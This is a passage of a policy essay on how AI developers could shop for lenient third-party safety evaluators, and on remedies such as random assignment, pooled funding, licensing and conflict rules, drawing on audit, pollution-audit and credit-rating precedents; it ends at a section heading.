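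The PCAOB has far more cases and still can't rank the best firms reliably. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the PCAOB reviewed 64 audits in 2025 at each of the four largest accounting firms. Deloitte and EY each had a deficiency rate of 5% (three audits), and KPMG had 13% (eight audits). If the firms were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The difference between KPMG and BDO, a smaller firm with deficiencies in 10 of 29 audits, is much harder to explain by chance.

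A rating of AI evaluators could separate competent ones from very poor ones with about 20 tests each, but a ranking of the competent ones would be mostly noise. With a dozen real evaluations a year, inspectors could read the working papers for all of them. The resulting grades would rest on the inspectors' judgement and could not be used to estimate a miss rate reliably.

### What inspections did for financial audits

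Every year the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, and some at random. The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, though the client's accounts may still be correct. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report before the board publishes the final one. The board keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm does not fix the problems. It published such criticisms in September (PCAOB, 2026).

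Most of the evidence suggests that these inspections improve audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* examined audits of companies' safeguards against accounting errors. After inspectors criticised an audit firm more heavily, its auditors issued more unfavourable opinions, and those opinions were warranted. This is hard to reconcile with auditors' complaint in interviews that inspectors' findings usually reflected differences in professional judgement. Audit fees also rose, so the clients paid for at least some of the improvement.

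Some foreign governments do not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB can inspect, and finds better audits where inspectors have access. The comparison is not conclusive, because countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a foreign auditor's first inspection also improved its audits of clients not listed in the United States. The PCAOB had no authority over those audits, which covered companies from 55 countries. The firms therefore seem to have changed how they worked in general, not only on audits that inspectors might read. An organization that rates AI evaluators would hope for the same effect on confidential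 evaluations.

*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* reaches a similar view of the research, but notes that this kind of oversight has strong critics and that most studies concern the American board. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspectors do not intend the reports as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Because inspectors mostly choose risky audits, an 8% deficiency rate does not mean that 8% of all audits are deficient. In April 2026, a board member was still asking whether the PCAOB should adopt a formal definition of audit quality, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). AI evaluators have fewer settled standards than accountants, so anyone rating them would find quality harder to define.

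### When outsiders doubt the rater

The combined deficiency rate of the four largest audit firms was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's fell from 37% to 28% to 5%. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, questions these figures in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. Kramer put the odds that chance explained the latest fall at 1 in 14,000, a figure he had an AI model calculate and then checked.

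Kramer is suspicious of the timing. President Trump's SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The board's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had all worked at EY, the firm that improved the most. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks the most plausible explanation is that the board or the SEC stepped in, perhaps to remove findings, but concedes that this theory is speculation based on more speculation.

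There are innocent explanations for the falling deficiency rates. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and rates had begun falling under the previous board. BDO's fell from 86% in 2023 to 60% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. In October 2026, PCAOB staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), though they work for the body whose leniency is in question.

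Comparisons with other countries don't settle the matter. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators worldwide found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024. Canada's regulator, CPAB (2026), reports that the share of inspected audits with significant findings barely changed, from 24% to 23%. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) counted a third fewer American enforcement actions against auditors than the year before, which fits a more relaxed regulator but isn't direct evidence about inspections.

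Outsiders can't tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient, just as a reader of a favourable AI evaluation can't tell whether the model is safe or the evaluator was lenient. A government that wanted AI companies to succeed could appoint a friendly rater, and one that disliked a particular evaluator could have its rating lowered.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the oversight body from political shifts and from government limits on funding and pay. Brundage and colleagues would give several governments the power to appoint and remove board members, draw funding from varied sources and fill many board seats with people from outside both AI and auditing. Formal independence is evidently not enough, since the SEC could replace most of the PCAOB's board even though the PCAOB is a nonprofit. Having several governments appoint the board would protect it better,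 if they could agree to share control. Testing evaluators with planted flaws would help too, because the rater could publish retired tests with their answers and anyone could then check the scores. A rater could still mark down evaluators for their views about AI risk, and Kalkar and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to identify political and ideological conflicts.

### How evaluators and developers would respond

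Evaluators would write their reports to please the rater. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that people who have to hit a target will optimise for it and neglect its purpose. If raters rewarded long explanations, reports would get longer. Evaluators might also avoid unusual methods that a rater could misunderstand. Raters can make ratings harder to game by choosing some of the work they review at random and by checking several kinds of evidence, since a polished report doesn't help an evaluator that misses planted flaws. A rater who punished only missed dangers could also make evaluators too harsh. Inspections don't seem to have had that effect in auditing, where the clients who got more unfavourable opinions deserved them.

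Publishing evaluators' grades could help developers find the most lenient evaluators. If a public table showed that one evaluator missed 10% of dangerous flaws and another missed 30%, a developer whose system had such a flaw could triple its chance of a pass by hiring the second. Insurers and customers could use the same table to give the second evaluator's reports less weight, but that would help only if they checked it and had some influence over the developer. It would be safer to publish only whether each evaluator met a demanding minimum and leave the detailed scores with the agency. Developers would still learn something from experience about which evaluators were lenient, so the agency could go further and stop them from choosing their evaluators.

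Audit regulators disagree about how much to publish. Canada's regulator began issuing reports on individual audit firms in March 2026. Publishing more is less risky in auditing than in AI evaluation, because investors reward a company for having a well-graded auditor.

Ratings could also shut out newcomers. An evaluator without a record gets no grade, and without a grade it may not get the work it needs to build a record. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the field is already concentrated in well-resourced places, that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk legal threats.

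Proficiency tests are the best way to rate a new evaluator, because an organisation can take one before it has a client. Kalkar and colleagues would pay for the tests with time-limited grants, and would keep the people who award the grants separate from those who approve evaluators. They would also require less paperwork from small organisations. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation gain experience by doing limited technical work on evaluations. A rater should mark a new evaluator as "not yet rated" rather than give it a low grade, which would suggest that it had failed.

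Raters can't see some of the most important work. Evaluators who examine unreleased models or a company's security may publish only a few paragraphs, and grading them on their public reasoning would penalize them for contract limits on what they can publish. Inspectors therefore need a legal right to read confidential files. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report and record of every evaluation to the oversight body, under strict security rules.

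A rater's own decisions may be kept secret. American law keeps almost everything about PCAOB inspections confidential except the published reports, so the public can't learn whether the board removed findings from a draft. But audit firms can tell their clients, and Kramer suggests that directors ask what changed between the draft and the final report, and why. An insurer could ask an AI evaluator the same questions before relying on its work, if the law allowed the evaluator to answer.

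## Assigning evaluators at random

A random draw would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer altogether. Anthropic has suggested one, Kalkar and colleagues have described much of what it would need, and Italy has chosen its town governments' auditors by lot since 2012.

### How a draw would work

An agency would first decide which evaluators qualify, and for what kind of work. Kalkar and colleagues would give this job to an oversight body and leave assignments to a separately governed administrator that neither companies nor evaluators help run. The pool for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon might contain only evaluators with suitable biologists, secure computers and staff free that month.

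The administrator would then remove anyone with a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude people who own shares in the developer or whose close relatives do, and would forbid evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Under the stricter conditions in the AI researchers' September letter, Accenture would not be in the pool.

To draw an evaluator, the administrator could publish the list of evaluators in advance and take its random number from a public lottery held afterwards, so that anyone could check the selection by repeating it. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) describes the Italian procedure. A computer in the local office of the Interior Ministry draws three names for each vacancy, in order. The town must appoint the first person, or the second if the first is ineligible or declines.

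The administrator would set the fee before the draw and pay the same amount regardless of what the evaluator finds. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying in stages, for instance when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it submits its report. They would not pay extra for finding more failures, because that would bias evaluators toward reporting failures. The evaluator would serve a fixed term and could not immediately draw the same developer again.

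Kalkar and colleagues would let the developer appeal only over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications. Someone else would have to decide the appeal within days, or a developer in a hurry could cite the delay as a reason to release its model untested.

In the leniency condition, *q* is the extra chance of keeping a client that an evaluator gains by softening its report. Random assignment brings *q* close to zero because the evaluator can't win its next assignment by pleasing the developer. But it doesn't remove other business between the evaluator and the developer, so the conflict check has to come first.

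### The Gujarat experiment

The best-known test of random assignment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where private auditors measure pollution from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it over two years with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000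 rupees ($480) for an audit on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers selected 233 of them by lot and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
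- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, measuring a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

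The other 240 plants kept choosing their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

Where plants chose the auditor, about 29% of readings were false reports of compliance. The pattern was clearest for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit, but 59% of the plants exceeded it in the back-checks. Auditors reported 73% of their dust readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range.

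Assigned auditors made about 80% fewer false reports of compliance, bringing the rate down to roughly 5%. They still reported 39% of their dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference depends partly on several very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

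The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where a penalty was likely to follow. An AI developer that faces no consequences for a bad report would have as little reason to respond as the plants slightly over the limit.

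### Which of the four changes did the work

In the Gujarat experiment, which advocates of random assignment often cite, every selected plant got the whole package rather than random assignment alone. Duflo and colleagues state that they cannot separate the effects of its parts. They had too few plants to test each one.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned. The firms were therefore responding to the terms on which they worked, and random assignment had not simply replaced dishonest firms with honest ones.

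Weak evidence suggests that the other parts mattered. Reported pollution at the selected plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But no group of plants received accuracy pay alone, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at comparison plants after a back-check there.

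Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor whose work nobody checks can take the higher fee and also a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, auditors who are back-checked still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, because plants will look for lenient auditors. A randomly assigned auditor can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

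Back-checks and accuracy pay will be the hardest parts to copy in AI evaluation. A second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. An administrator could likewise rerun a test in which a model answers 500 set questions, but there is no correct answer for scoring an evaluator's judgement that a company's safety argument is weak. If accuracy pay produced much of the improvement in Gujarat, assigning AI evaluators at random without it would achieve less.

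Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they caution that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal the weaknesses of such a system, such as possible collusion between the auditors and the people doing the back-checks.

### Assigned auditors in Italy and South Korea

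A reform in Italy comes closer to testing assignment by itself. Every Italian town needs professional auditors to review its budget and accounts, and until 2012 the mayor effectively chose them for a three-year term that could be renewed once. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a random draw but kept the same rules on pay. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ran out, so Vannutelli could compare towns that switched early with towns that had yet to switch, using the accounts of 5,603 towns from 2007 to 2015.

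The draw cut the ties between mayors and auditors. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 57% were reappointed for a second term. Afterwards, both figures were about 1% or less. The share of auditors with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%.

Towns with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their net budget surplus by 8%. They collected over 20% more property tax and did not cut spending. Tax rates did not rise, so the extra revenue apparently came from enforcing the tax on owners whom mayors had previously left alone. The gains appeared as soon as the new auditor arrived and lasted for the whole term.

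These results show how towns behaved, not whether audit reports became more accurate, and Italian town auditors advise on the budget as well as checking it. The reform also ended both reappointment and the mayor's power to choose the auditor. Vannutelli found signs that ending reappointment had its own effect, because towns improved more if the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term, and so could be reappointed, than in a final term.

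South Korea assigns auditors to companies, though not at random. After an accounting scandal at the shipbuilder Daewoo, legislators changed the law so that, from 2020, most listed companies choose their own auditor for six years and then must accept one chosen by the financial regulator for the next three. The regulator matches large companies with large audit firms. Audit fees rose, and companies complained that they had no bargaining power with a firm they could not refuse. Gujarat avoided that problem by fixing the fee in advance. It is hard to tell how much the Korean assignments improved audits, because the same reforms introduced standard audit hours, which could raise both quality and fees regardless of who picked the auditor.

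### The American plan to assign credit raters

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board that would assign an agency to give each new structured security its first rating, according to HousingWire. Negotiators from the two chambers then replaced it with section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act.

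Section 939F required the SEC to study the idea within two years and then write a rule preventing issuers from choosing who gives the initial rating. According to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), the SEC had to use the Senate's system unless it decided that another would serve the public better. But it had to write a rule only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", so it could write none.

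The SEC's staff delivered the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in December 2012. It compared an assignment system with changing how agencies are paid and with strengthening an existing rule, 17g-5, that helps agencies the issuer has not hired to publish their own ratings. Its cover states that the commission had expressed no view on the findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff recommended a roundtable as the next step. The roundtable took place on 14 May 2013, and no assignment rule followed.

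Industry groups had lobbied hard against the plan. The Financial Services Roundtable called the Senate's system "costly, imperfect, and untested". SIFMA, which represents securities firms, objected to a government board setting fees and controlling the market. It also argued that assigning raters would tie the government more closely to credit ratings, while another part of Dodd-Frank aimed to remove them from regulation. ASF (2013), the trade body for securitization, predicted new conflicts of interest and preferred a stronger Rule 17g-5. Dayen (2013), a journalist, wrote in *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform* that the rating agencies had so far fended off any change to their business model.

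According to CEPR (2015), the Washington think tank rather than the European economists' network, the main substantive argument against the amendment was that the SEC might assign a security to an agency that wasn't qualified to rate it. SEC figures show that eight agencies had registered to rate asset-backed securities, but three of them had produced about 94% of the outstanding ratings. Choosing among the eight with equal probability would have sent more than 60% of the work to the other five, which had produced about 6% of the ratings.

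The SEC also had to study whether assignment would create moral hazard, since investors might treat a rating from a government-assigned agency as a government guarantee. A hospital could make the same mistake with a report from a government-assigned AI evaluator. The evaluator could state on the report's first page that the government assigned it but did not endorse the model, though some buyers might not read the statement.

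Congress left the decision to an agency that could study the plan indefinitely. Legislators who want AI evaluators assigned at random could avoid this by requiring random assignment in the law and leaving only the details to the agency.

### One lenient evaluator in five

Suppose five evaluators qualify to test a developer's model. Four are strict and pass an unsafe model 20% of the time, and one is lenient and passes it 80% of the time. A developer that wants a pass and knows which evaluator is lenient will always choose that one. Random assignment cuts the developer's chance of getting the lenient evaluator to one in five.

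A developer that can refuse one draw will keep the lenient evaluator if it comes up first, and otherwise draw again from the remaining four. Its chance of getting the lenient evaluator is then 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/4), or 40%. Each further refusal adds 20 points, so four refusals are equivalent to free choice. If the developer can't tell which evaluator is lenient, its chance stays at 20% even if it refuses.

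Conflict-of-interest rules can also raise the chance of drawing a lenient evaluator. In a pool of four strict evaluators and one lenient one, excluding two of the strict evaluators raises that chance from 20% to 33%. A developer could arrange this by hiring strict evaluators for small, unrelated jobs. The oversight body could prevent that by requiring everyone in the pool to refuse other work from frontier developers.

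| Rule | Chance of getting the lenient evaluator | Chance that the unsafe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses | 100% | 80% |
| Draw | 20% | 32% |
| Draw, with two strict evaluators excluded | 33% | 40% |
| Draw, with one refusal | 40% | 44% |
| Draw, with two excluded and one refusal | 67% | 60% |

Evaluators can refuse too. In Italy, about 20% of the auditors drawn first turned the job down, mainly because they lived too far away, and their refusals were unrelated to the town's finances. AI evaluators might be more selective. A strict one might decline to spend months at a developer known for withholding records, while a lenient one would accept. If each of the four strict evaluators declined half the time and the lenient one never did, the lenient one would get the job 39% of the time. A rule that evaluators must accept assignments or leave the pool would prevent this, but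 could also drive good evaluators out.

Even with a perfectly random draw, if six developers each drew from the five evaluators, one or two on average would get the lenient one. Because they would be assigned by chance, an agency could compare the evaluators' findings without worrying that developers with something to hide had gathered around one of them. The agency would still need ratings or inspections to remove the lenient evaluator.

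Random assignment also does not stop a developer from commissioning extra evaluations and publicising the most favourable one. The developer would need to publish the assigned evaluator's report, and readers would need to know which report that was.

### A small pool

Italy had over 150,000 registered accountants who could serve as auditors, and nearly 14,000 newcomers joined the list after the reform. Freedman estimated that there were a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world. After excluding those that lack the right specialists, have conflicts of interest or are already busy, an administrator might have two evaluators left, or only one, which would make random assignment impossible.

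Taking only highly rated evaluators, as Anthropic suggests, makes the pool even smaller. If developers also barred embedded evaluators from working at a rival at the same time, six developers would need at least six evaluators with enough staff to embed.

Lowering the requirements would enlarge the pool of evaluators but make mismatches more likely. A group that is excellent at finding security flaws might be assigned a test of biological knowledge. Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations, or a lead evaluator and specialist subcontractors, share a job as long as one of them remained accountable. An administrator could then choose the lead at random and add biologists afterwards, provided the developer had no say in picking them.

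Some tests require security clearance because knowing what a weapon-maker needs may involve classified information. Clearances take time and usually exclude foreign nationals, many of whom work in this field. The government offices that grant clearances would in effect decide who can enter the draw for these tests.

Nor does a draw cure shared blind spots. To reduce them, the administrator could group evaluators by method and draw one from each group.

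### After the draw

An assigned evaluator may still work in the developer's offices and depend on the developer's staff for explanations, and its own employees may hope for a job with the developer later. Italian towns could not dismiss an auditor without proving misconduct, whether or not the mayor had chosen the auditor, so protection from dismissal was not enough by itself. Banning the evaluator's employees from taking jobs with the developer for a year or two after the evaluation would help, but it would deter some recruits.

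Access may be the bigger problem. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access because it had come to trust METR, and it would have had less reason to trust an unfamiliar evaluator assigned at random. Random assignment makes it hard for a developer to shop for an evaluator, but the developer can still make the assigned one wait for records or claim that a request would expose trade secrets. Even in Gujarat, assigned auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so plants could run their pollution controls for the day, though the back-checks were unannounced.

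Assignment therefore has to come with a legal right to information. Without such a right, a strict evaluator chosen at random could learn less than a friendly one the developer invited. Kalkar and colleagues would also have an arbitrator make binding decisions on access.

Approving individual members of an evaluator's team, as OpenAI does in many cases, would also give a developer a partial right of refusal. If the draw produced a strict organisation with ten qualified researchers, the developer could cite security concerns to reject the four most demanding. To prevent this, the administrator could run the background checks itself and give the developer no veto.

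### Who controls the list

A public lottery protects only the last step of the process. Officials who want a friendly result, or want to punish a developer they dislike, would have more success manipulating the earlier steps. They could write the qualifications, decide how to treat conflicts of interest, or time the draw for a month when the strictest evaluators are busy. The replacement of most of the PCAOB's board shows how quickly a government can change who makes such decisions.

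Kalkar and colleagues would have a committee assign evaluators. Its members would serve fixed terms and must disclose conflicts of interest and step aside when they have one. The administrator could also publish every exclusion, with its reason, before each draw. Outsiders could then see when an evaluator had dropped off the list, which would be hard to hide in a pool of ten.

Organizations that lose the power to choose who audits them may also win it back. In December 2019, seven years after the Italian draw began, large towns negotiated a partial reversal that let them choose the head of their audit committee again. A frontier developer with more money than most towns could lobby for something similar, such as the right to name the lead evaluator while the others are still drawn at random.

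### Rotation and matching by expertise

Rotation makes a company change its evaluator every few years but can leave it free to pick the next one. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory rotation for financial auditors ahead of the 2002 reform of the profession, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation limits how much business an evaluator can hope for from one client, which reduces *V* in the leniency condition. The Italian comparison of first and final terms suggests that rotation does some good.

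But Gujarat already required rotation, barring audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row. False reports were still routine because the plant could choose another lenient firm when the term ran out. A reputation for leniency also benefits an evaluator that must leave a client, since other clients will hear of it.

In matching by expertise, an administrator picks the evaluator best suited to the job. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a version of this to a pure lottery. Evaluators would submit plans, and the administrator would discard those that fell short on skill or security and compare prices among the rest. A rotation or a competition would decide between evaluators of similar quality. This approach suits a field where few people can do the hardest tests, but it relies heavily on the administrator's judgement, which developers and politicians can try to influence.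 It also favours established evaluators with polished proposals.

| Method | Who picks the evaluator | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation alone | The developer, every few years | Limits dependence on one client | The next evaluator can be lenient too |
| Matching by expertise | An administrator | Puts specialists on hard problems | Depends on the administrator's judgement |
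| Random draw | Nobody | Stops the developer from steering the choice | Can pick an evaluator poorly suited to the job |

The Italian evidence on expertise is mixed. One version of Vannutelli's abstract reports that the reform's effects grew with the auditors' expertise. In the revised paper, small towns improved mainly when the draw sent them an auditor who had never audited a town but had as much general accounting experience as the others. An administrator who required evaluators to have experience with frontier developers might therefore exclude people who would do the job well, and would certainly favour those with existing ties to the companies.

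An administrator could combine these methods by filtering the pool by skill, drawing at random from whoever remains and limiting each assignment to three years. This works best for capability and safeguard tests, where a specialist can start quickly. Reviewing a company's safety claims takes longer to learn, because the evaluator has to find out how the company makes decisions and which records matter. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books.

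An evaluator new to a company also relies more on what the company tells it. Italian towns improved immediately under auditors they had never met, but town accounts follow a standard format, unlike frontier developers' internal systems. One solution is to assign two evaluators to each developer and replace one at a time, so that one of them always knows the company. Six developers would then need twelve assignments, so five evaluators would each have to work for two or three rival developers at once, which some developers have wanted to prevent.

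## Pooled funding, licensing, registration and insurance as safeguards

Even if a draw determines who evaluates a developer, somebody still has to pay the evaluator, decide who may enter the pool and find out what other reports the developer has bought. Several proposals deal with these problems, with or without a draw, but none blocks all five forms of evaluator shopping. In the table, "exposed" means that a developer could still shop in that way, but outsiders would see it.

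| Form of shopping | Pooled fund | Licences and conflict rules | Register of evaluations | Compulsory insurance | Government evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a lenient evaluator | Blocked if the fund chooses | Shorter list to pick from | Open | Becomes a choice of insurer | Blocked |
| Publishing only the best report | Open | Open | Exposed | Insurer may find out; the public may not | Open |
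| Restricting scope or access | Partly blocked | Open | Exposed | Insurer can refuse cover | Blocked only with a legal right of access |
| Dropping a critical evaluator | Blocked if the fund chooses | Open | Exposed | Open | Blocked if testing is compulsory |
| Seeking the easiest standard | Open | Open if states license separately | Exposed | Open | Open if governments compete |

### A common fund

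*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. The top companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, which is comparable to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. The fund would both choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run it, partly because competitors who pool money can face antitrust problems.

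At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would buy at least 16 basic evaluations. It would cover little of the cost of embedded evaluation, in which Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year.

Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the initial funding. A voluntary fund would depend on its largest contributors. If one company spent $100 billion and five others $19 billion each, the largest would supply about half the fund and could leave at any time. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta finances the board through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

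Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose a law requiring companies to pay in advance, with fees on a sliding scale. Their main model is the support fee that finances the PCAOB. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay it, the SEC approves the budget, and a company that doesn't pay faces legal action. The fee is a useful model for collecting money but not for choosing evaluators, because it funds only the overseer, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget even though the fee is compulsory.

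The Federation of American Scientists, which has proposed a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators, also wants to pool funding for evaluations. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation thinks governments should contribute alongside companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Public money would make the fund depend less on developers, though more on politicians. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. The institute has one committee to oversee its research and another to review the results, and both are separate from the sponsors.

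A fund that pays whichever evaluator the developer picks would change very little, because the evaluator would still win its next job by pleasing the developer, and *q* and *V* in the leniency condition would stay the same. The fund's administrator has to choose the evaluator. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, it would compare evaluators' competing proposals. It would not see the findings, so it could not reward a particular result. It would also keep a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The reserve could pay for back-checks like those in Gujarat.

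The best evidence that the payer matters comes from S&P's switch in 1974 from charging investors for its corporate bond ratings to charging issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose after the switch until they no longer differed from Moody's. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where it had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

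This is one change at one agency, and a higher rating is not always less accurate. But a general change in S&P's methods does not easily explain the pattern across bonds. The Gujarat experiment also stopped inspected parties from paying for their own inspections, though it changed three other things at the same time.

Developers can withhold access as well as money. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A pooled fund would not help an evaluator that fears losing access unless the law also gave assigned evaluators a right to access.

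Evaluators would also try to please the administrator. They might promise quick work at a low price, or copy the style of proposals that had won before. Kalkar and colleagues would count the quality of past work when awarding jobs, which brings back the difficulties of rating evaluators. Developers who could no longer influence the evaluator could still lobby to keep the levy low. An underfunded administrator could afford only short evaluations, which would help a developer hide problems almost as much as a friendly evaluator would.

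### Licences that officials can withdraw

Licensing limits which evaluators a developer can choose, and those evaluators risk losing their licences. An Ohio bill, HB 628, would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The second ground is useful because even a strict evaluator with no conflict of interest can issue worthless passes if its test is outdated.

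Revocation is so severe that officials may rarely use it. In the earlier example, an evaluator gained $10 million from leniency and would lose $120 million if its licence were revoked. If officials revoked the licence in only one proven case out of ten, the average cost of getting caught would be $12 million, and checks would have to catch more than 83% of cases to make leniency unprofitable. A suspension that reliably cost the evaluator $40 million would do the same if checks caught more than 25% of cases. Licensing therefore needs smaller penalties that officials are willing to impose every time.

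Legislators can also weaken the threat of lawsuits by accident. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026 that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have protected licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Such immunity might draw more organisations into a small field. But people harmed by a model could not sue an evaluator for carelessness, so evaluators would have less to lose.

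Under a licensing scheme, a developer can still hire the most lenient licensed evaluator and withhold the reports it doesn't like. If states license evaluators separately, the developer can also choose among states, much as medical device makers could apply to a notified body anywhere in the European Union.

### Side business, shares and job offers

Conflict-of-interest rules aim to change the evaluator's motives. Kalkar and colleagues base their ban on evaluators selling advice to the companies they evaluate on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie blame that income for the auditor's failure to challenge Enron's accounts.

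A ban copied from that Act would miss much of Accenture's conflict of interest, because it would cover services sold to Anthropic but not the business of installing Claude for other companies. The AI researchers' September letter, which objected to any other significant commercial business with frontier companies, comes closer to covering it, but someone would still have to decide what counts as significant.

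Share ownership is a particular problem in AI. Koivula and Tlaie note that some of the best technical evaluators will come from AI companies, and that these people usually cannot sell their shares until some time after receiving them, even if they want to. Barring them from evaluating the company whose shares they hold, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would lose the field much less expertise than barring them from evaluation altogether. There are six large developers, so someone who holds shares in one can still evaluate the other five, unless the shares give them an interest in harming that company's rivals.

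Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between AI developers and evaluators, in either direction. These would keep people from judging systems they recently helped to build, and make it harder for developers to reward a lenient evaluator with a job. Both waits have a serious drawback, because evaluators and developers draw on the same workforce. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the developers, and that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector. A two-year wait could exclude the people who know most about how current models work, and their knowledge would be out of date by the time they could use it.

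A short wait combined with a longer ban on examining one's former employer would deter fewer recruits. But none of these rules affects a developer that prefers an evaluator for its lenient standards and has no other dealings with it.

### Registering every evaluation before it starts

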